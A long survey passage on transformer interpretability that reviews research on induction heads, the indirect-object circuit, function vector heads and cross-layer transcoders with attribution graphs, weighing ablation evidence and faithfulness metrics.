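Induction heads became prominent because they appear suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose quickly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

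Predictions for individual words changed as expected if the models were copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large models. They gave six arguments:

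1. Timing. The heads and the improvement appear together in dozens of models. But something else could cause both. Training may reach a point at which composition in general becomes possible, with induction heads as only one result.
2. A changed architecture. They let each key mix in the key of the previous position, k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, with s learned for each head. In A B C A, setting s to 0 would give B the key of A, so one layer would be enough. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. This shows that induction is sufficient for the improvement, but a large model could have other mechanisms as well.
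3. Ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models.
4. Abstract behaviour. Some heads in a 40-layer model that copied random tokens also did more. One attended to the matching word in a translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. These were selected examples, so they cannot show how much in-context learning such heads perform.
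5. Mechanism. In small models, the weights show how the heads work and why they should help with later tokens. Matching on abstract features instead of tokens would need no change to the basic design.
6. Continuity. The measurements look alike in small and large models, which suggests that the mechanism is the same. Larger models also have more heads to spare for other kinds of composition.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its own evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning. It considers the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, causal but weaker for small models with MLPs, and mainly correlational for large models.

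The translation head was in layer 7 of 40, while the example of a purely literal copying head was in layer 21. The more abstract behaviour appeared in the earlier layer, which doesn't fit a simple rise in abstraction with depth, though two examples are too few to establish a rule.

### What ablations found later

Later ablations support part of the hypothesis. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function vector heads, which pass on a representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. In all three models tested, removing induction heads did more damage to the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, while removing function vector heads did more damage to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Both measures are called in-context learning, but a result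 about one doesn't carry over to the other. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) also describes heads that copy whole words or concepts and work alongside the token-level induction heads.

Even verbatim copying rarely depends on a few heads alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, which removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit each model got from repeated text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in small open models and, separately, the MLP in the same layer. In the smallest Pythia model, ablating the MLP damaged copying more than ablating the head (2.16 against 1.41 on the paper's score).

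Models can also learn to copy without the attention pattern that defines induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised models for prefix matching during training, and some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading from positions one step away from the usual one. In the worked example, a head could in principle attend to C, which carries the label "preceded by B", and copy B from that label. A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still be able to copy.

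Models also form fewer induction heads when they have another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15.

### What has to be in place before the heads form

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the sudden transition in two-layer attention-only models. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the images, and the model had to give its label. At first the models guessed between the two labels in the input and were right 50% of the time. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

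To find the cause, they set chosen activations to fixed values throughout training and watched what the rest of the model learned. They identified three parts that have to develop and interact. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had treated as easy and mostly ignored. Each part improves smoothly, but the circuit needs all three. As a rough illustration, suppose the circuit's performance were the product of the three parts' strengths. As each strength rose from 0.3 to 0.9, performance would rise from under 0.03 to 0.73, so steady improvement in the parts would look like a sudden change in the circuit.

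These models also show why removing single heads can be misleading. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%, because the weaker heads together made up for it. When only that head was kept, accuracy was 98%. Previous-token heads were redundant too, and each could serve several induction heads. A model with only one working head in its second layer still learned the task, but more slowly.

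For language models, the time of formation turns out to be predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

In the formula, U is the number of weight updates before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Larger updates therefore mean that the heads start to form after fewer updates but more tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The period that Olsson and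 colleagues observed therefore likely reflects how they trained their models.

When more of the training text contained repeated pairs of tokens, the induction heads became stronger but did not start to form earlier. No induction heads formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the text segments contained a repeated pair. Induction heads apparently form only when the training text gives the model enough opportunities to copy.

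### Removing previous-token heads from larger models

If induction heads depend on key composition, removing previous-token heads should stop them from working even though their own weights are untouched. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this on three open models with about a billion active parameters. In each of 2,000 sequences of random tokens, the token pair A B occurred once and A appeared again at the end. Xu removed the eight or nine heads that most clearly attended to the previous token and counted how often the model still ranked B first.

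| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

All three results go in the predicted direction, but the intact models succeeded less than 5% of the time. OLMo 1B got only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. These few successes disappear without the previous-token heads, but with so few, the test can't show how much the models rely on the circuit when they copy successfully.

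The controls are also weak. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated most of the successes too. Xu reports the same three control figures for a separate test that removed only three or four induction heads, so the random heads may not match the heads removed here in number and layer. In a related test on Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30% depending on which random heads were removed, so a removal that should have made little difference could nearly abolish the behaviour or make it several times more common. In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads were in both the previous-token and induction sets, so part of the effect may come from removing induction heads directly.

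In a smaller model that got 16.1% right, removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten. This fits the redundancy that Singh and colleagues found. The fall from 0.70 to 0.01 in Fittschen and colleagues' model is better evidence for the dependence, though it comes from a much smaller model.

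The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head it supplies, but neither has to be at a particular depth. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studied models with 2 to 32 layers on an artificial task that requires finding a match and copying what follows, and previous-token heads always appeared in an earlier layer than induction heads. Xu found induction heads in layers 4 and 7 of Pythia 1B (counting from zero), but in layers 2, 4 and 12 of OLMo 1B. OLMo's strongest previous-token head was in layer 11, so it could supply only the induction head in layer 12, and those in layers 2 and 4 must rely on heads in earlier layers. The positions of induction heads can differ even between models of the same design. When Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the same randomly initialised layers, but with different embeddings, tokenizers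 and orders of data, no induction head appeared in the same place in all three.

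## Larger circuits made of attention heads

An induction head depends on one earlier head, but some circuits need three or four heads acting in turn. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced such a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

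### From the repeated name to the answer

A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together do something like this. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that tests one connection at a time. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three different names, but let the change reach only a chosen later component, such as another head's query. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the connection mattered.

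They started at the logits and worked backwards. In the order in which the model computes it, the signal runs as follows, counting layers from zero:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend to the first "John".
2. Previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 mark "went" as preceded by "John". Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 then attend from the second "John" to "went". Like the duplicate-token heads, they write information about where the first "John" was.
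3. At the final "to", four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
4. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use it in their queries, which lowers their attention to "John". On average they give "Mary" 59% of their attention, and they copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction.

Two more heads, called negative name movers, in layers 10 and 11, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

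The circuit uses all three kinds of composition: key composition in step 2, value composition in step 3 and query composition in step 4. When the researchers patched only the route from the inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is direct evidence that the name movers depend on the inhibition heads.

The induction heads have an unusual role here. Their standard effect would be to raise the score of "went", but this circuit uses them to locate the first "John". To find out what the inhibition heads pass on, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit

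logit difference = 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name information is intact, 0 if it concerns a random name, and −1 if it concerns the other name. When P is −1 and T is 1, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so "John" is now the more likely of the two names. The inhibition heads therefore mainly pass on the position of a name and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

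If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of "John" instead gave 0.4%.

### Backup heads and the 87% score

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads compensated, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers. Four of the eight had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. Two of the eight are in layer 9, alongside two of the ablated heads, so the ablation cannot have changed their output. The negative name movers also became less negative, so this case involves both self-repair mechanisms described earlier.

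To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference was then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, or how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel, either one would score well on faithfulness while leaving out the other. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were close for randomly chosen heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 logits. The circuit also omits the MLPs, which ran normally throughout, even though ablating all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model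 unable to do the task.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the 87% depends heavily on how the test is done. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads pushed the median score well above 100%. Ablating every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specification, lowered it. The order of averaging also matters. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, averaging the differences first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%.

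Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation helps determine what a circuit must explain. Replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the mechanism that supplies it. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) addresses a different ambiguity by separately scoring how well circuits perform and how closely they match the model, over a range of circuit sizes.

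High faithfulness scores do not identify a unique circuit either. One automated method tested in *CircuitKIT* (2026) scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two measures of faithfulness, but its top 15 components included none of the heads that Wang and colleagues found. Twelve of the 15 were MLPs, so part of the disagreement comes from which types of component each method could select. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size whose quality was known. In one set of comparisons on the indirect object task, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score 33.9% of the time when ablated activations were replaced with average values, and 3.9% of the time when they were replaced with zeros.

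In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence. They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits with different connections can therefore describe the same computation, so it is safer to read a published circuit as one sufficient set of parts than as the only one.

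### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be little simpler than the model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for shared parts in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They first found that it also contains the indirect object circuit known from GPT-2 small. The inhibition heads were in layers 12 and 13 and the main name movers in layers 15 to 19, in the same order as in GPT-2 small and at similar relative depths.

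In the second task, the prompt lists coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were shared, including most of the heads that detect repetition and most that copy the answer. The two circuits differed mainly in their middle stages. The indirect object circuit steers the name movers away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit uses "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the object in the question. Blocking these heads' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

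GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative name mover to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This isn't a practical repair, because it requires knowing the wrong answers in advance. But the name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted, which shows that the later heads respond to inhibition in the new task as they do in the old one.

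Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model can't do this itself because its layers run in a fixed order. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12, so information about which object matters may arrive too late for inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 to use. They have not tested this explanation.

Reuse has limits, since the same comparison found essentially no overlap between the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and a circuit for comparing numbers. The original analysis of the indirect object circuit used only 15 sentence templates. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuit persists when the prompts vary, but with additional input connections.

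### Function vectors

Copying a name from the prompt is a narrow form of in-context learning. In few-shot learning, the answer often does not appear in the prompt at all. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched for the heads that carry this information:

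1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer define the task.
3. Insert one head's average output into these runs and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks were mostly in early-middle layers. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is called that task's function vector. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These results cover only questions that the model could answer when given examples.

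The same vector had much less effect when added in late layers, where it should also work if it contained the answer. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a computation in later layers, so those layers depend on the heads that supply it. Their experiments do not identify the components that carry out the computation.

### Which heads carry few-shot learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads of each kind. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others they overlapped by 5% to 15%. Function vector heads were in slightly deeper layers on average.

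However, heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore damage few-shot learning by also removing some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still caused a large drop in few-shot performance. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

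This contradicts the broad reading of Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis. On their own loss-based measure, however, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters.

The comparison also favours function vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Testing on separate tasks prevents direct leakage but doesn't remove this advantage.

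### Several circuits in succession

In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads. The reverse never happened. The authors consider two explanations:

- Induction is a stepping stone, and some heads abandon it once they learn something more useful. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never showed induction.
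- These heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. In that case heads that only carry function vectors should matter less, but ablating them did substantial damage.

Removing induction heads during training would test whether the later heads need them, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

A small model shows a similar succession more clearly. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a model with two attention layers and a final classifier to label items. Each prompt gave four labelled items from one of three tasks, and every task assigned the labels differently. The model had to infer the task because copying a label would not answer the question. It formed three circuits in turn:

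| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attends to the item in question | Attends to the item in question | 30–40% |
| 2 | Attends to the labels in the examples | Attends to the item in question | About 75% |
| 3 | Joins each example item to its label | Attends to the joined pairs | 100% |

Labels alone can help a model rule out wrong answers. In a simpler case with two tasks, nine items and a different label for each item, the item in question has two possible labels, one per task. If one of them appears among the four examples, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. Elimination therefore gives the right label in half of all prompts (4/8). Choosing at random is right half the time in the rest, so overall accuracy is 75%.

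Only the third circuit needs the first layer to combine each item with its label before the second layer uses the result. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the layers several attention heads, accuracy rose more smoothly, although the circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth training curve in a large model could hide similar abrupt changes.

### Copying words and copying tokens

Some heads, called concept induction heads, copy the meaning of a word instead of its tokens. To find them, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that raise the probability of the second token of a word such as "waxwing" just before the word begins. A head that copies one token at a time should mainly affect the probability of the first token. They found concept induction heads in four open models. These heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where early layers have already assembled its meaning.

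The heads that copy meaning were concentrated in early-middle layers, while token induction heads, which copy literal tokens, were scattered and more often late. Literal copying therefore tends to happen deeper in the network than the copying of meaning, which is the reverse of the order we would expect if abstraction rose steadily with depth.

Ablating the concept heads made models worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Ablating the token heads impaired nonsense copying but not the other tasks. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

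Concept heads and function vector heads also have different effects on translation. Copying the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt made the model produce the Chinese word for "child". Copying function vector heads' outputs between prompts changed the output language but kept the original word's meaning. The categories still overlap, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head was also the strongest function vector head.

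### Choosing between earlier occurrences

A basic induction head cannot choose between successors when a token has been followed by several different ones. In a text about San Antonio and San Francisco, for example, either "Antonio" or "Francisco" could follow "San". In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in three Qwen2.5 models using random tokens. They arranged the same tokens into chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then repeated the chunks in random order. Because "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, the model has to use the preceding tokens to predict what comes next. In some sequences, the chunks formed larger repeating units.

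All three models learned to predict the sequences. Induction heads in earlier layers attended to successors from any chunk, while some in later layers learned to attend to successors from the right chunk. Probes on the outputs of certain other heads could detect whether a chunk matched the one before it. Matches between the larger units became detectable in later layers than matches between chunks, as one would expect if the model builds the larger units from chunks.

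Saanum and colleagues tested one such dependence in the 1.5-billion-parameter model by ablating a layer-13 head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to successors, but it largely lost its preference for the right chunk. They infer that the layer-13 head supplies context beyond the previous token. Other previous-token heads may have preserved the basic matching, so the experiment does not show exactly what the ablated head contributed.

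Removing all the heads that identify chunks sharply reduced accuracy in all three models, far more than removing the same number of other heads. The test on ordinary language was much smaller, with 16 sentences in two orders each, and measured only where the induction heads attended. Saanum and colleagues doubt that matching contexts is enough to infer an abstract rule from a few examples.

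## Following features from one layer to the next

An attention head belongs to one layer, so a circuit made of heads shows where each step takes place. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, which all layers share, so it can persist until a later layer cancels it. If most features persist, neighbouring layers contain nearly the same features, and a feature's layer is only the layer where it first appears. A hierarchy has to consist of the links from old features to new ones if layers keep replacing them.

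### Dictionaries trained one layer at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activation vector x at one layer and computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)
x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The matrix E and the constants b determine each feature's strength fᵢ, and the dictionary vector dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum, while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The part of x that the sum misses is the reconstruction error.

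Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so nothing links feature 4,000 in layer 8 to feature 4,000 in layer 9. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells and colleagues (2024) matched features after training, using statistical relationships between features in adjacent layers. Many features passed from one layer to the next. Others behaved roughly like logical combinations of earlier features, such as "A and B", and some became more specialised.

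A feature with no match in the next layer is harder to interpret, because the difference may come from how the SAEs were trained. For example, one SAE might learn a single feature for dogs and the next a separate feature for each breed. Lawson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a single SAE on the residual streams of all layers. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer differed between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. In larger models, features tended to be active at more layers.

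### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which encodes several layers into one shared set of features. Leaving out constants,

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … )
x_ℓ ≈ D_ℓ f, for every layer ℓ

In a crosscoder, each feature has a single strength per token but a separate direction vector at each layer. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer. A feature that persists across layers needs only one dictionary entry, even if its direction changes. But a crosscoder takes early and late layers together as input, so it can't show which features the model computed from which others.

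MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing features from one layer to the next, because a typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored using transcoders to avoid this problem. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through a wider layer of sparsely active features. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same position then depends on the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

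Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature write to more than one layer. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises

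Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where y_ℓ is the real MLP output, λ and c are constants, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end. The second term is the price of using a feature.

| Dictionary | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer | The same activations |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The activations at all of those layers |
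| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on two closed Anthropic models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Features persisted across layers to different degrees. Some wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote to every layer up to the last, and most fell in between. With a CLT in place of all its MLPs, the 18-layer model kept its top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

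### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". They build the graph in four steps:

1. Run the original model, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors of its layer normalisation, and hold both fixed.
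2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed, so that the output exactly matches the original.
3. Make a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token, and calculate how much each one contributes directly to the later ones.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

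Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s → t) = a_s Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's strength, d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's reading vector. The matrix J_ℓ accounts for the route from source to target, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one before the target's. Suppose a feature in layer 3 has strength 2, and a target at the same position reads in layer 6. If no attention head carries the signal, J_ℓ leaves the written vectors unchanged. If the vectors written at layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 with the target's reading vector, these sum to 0.7, and the edge is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A target's total input is the sum of all its incoming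 edges, and the target is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the right letter in the right place, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because the attention patterns are frozen. The graph shows what a head copies but not why it attended there. For an induction head, it would show the copied token but not the match that led the head to it.

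Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. For pruning, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these values, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning by influence typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. For one acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and lighter pruning left 236.

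Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. If an output gets 75% of its input from a feature and the rest from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from an error term, the score is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit for the feature's edge to the output.

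CLTs gave shorter paths and higher replacement scores than separate transcoders for each layer. In the graphs for one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For another prompt, the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37 respectively, although completeness was almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). Averages over many prompts also favoured the CLT.

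The error terms force the outputs to agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that the graph shows the model's own mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervened on the original model. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph. In a broader test, the influence between pairs of features in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they made the same changes in the frozen model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so single edges are better supported than long chains. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

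### When a dictionary skips a step

Shorter paths are an improvement only if the missing steps were redundant. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the graph is easier to read and one missing feature can't break the path. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph did not show. They acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents it.

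Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training encourages such omissions. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

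If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. Otherwise, both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is positive only if both pairs differ. The computation has two steps because i takes the outputs of the first four neurons as input.

The researchers then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features responded to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders were just as accurate and kept the second step of the computation.

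Lange and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which grows less when an existing feature writes to another layer than when a new feature is added. Ignoring the tanh, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of two layers has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, the joint length of its vectors, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2. With N layers the penalties are √N and N. Having an early feature also write the later result therefore adds less to the penalty than using an additional feature to compute it.

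Some computations can't be reduced to a few early features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature which adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can't represent a sum in one step. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. XOR has the same problem, and the toy CLT handled it with one feature for each of the four true cases. Such a lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but may be infeasible in a language model, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. CLT graphs of real models do contain intermediate steps, such as "Texas" between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

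The evidence from open models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they were spread over all layers. The Gemma CLT and per-layer transcoders came from different groups, so other differences in training may have affected that comparison.

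Lange and colleagues also compared explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features matter, but it doesn't establish which graph is right overall. Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy network that computes absolute values, for which a transcoder can learn a mechanism different from the network's own.

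In the comments on the post, one reader asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives wrong answers, arguing that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new data. Lange replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently, as with multiplication by repeated addition and by the method taught in schools. Another reader had tried the remedy that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, penalising each layer's output vector separately. This made little difference to how active features were distributed over layers in CLTs for Qwen 3 models, so the joint-length penalty may not be the main cause of the imbalance.

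### Predicting the next layer's features

A dictionary could instead learn the links between neighbouring layers explicitly. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. If h_t is the stream entering layer t,

z_t = TopK(E_t h_t)
ĥ_t+1 = D_t z_t
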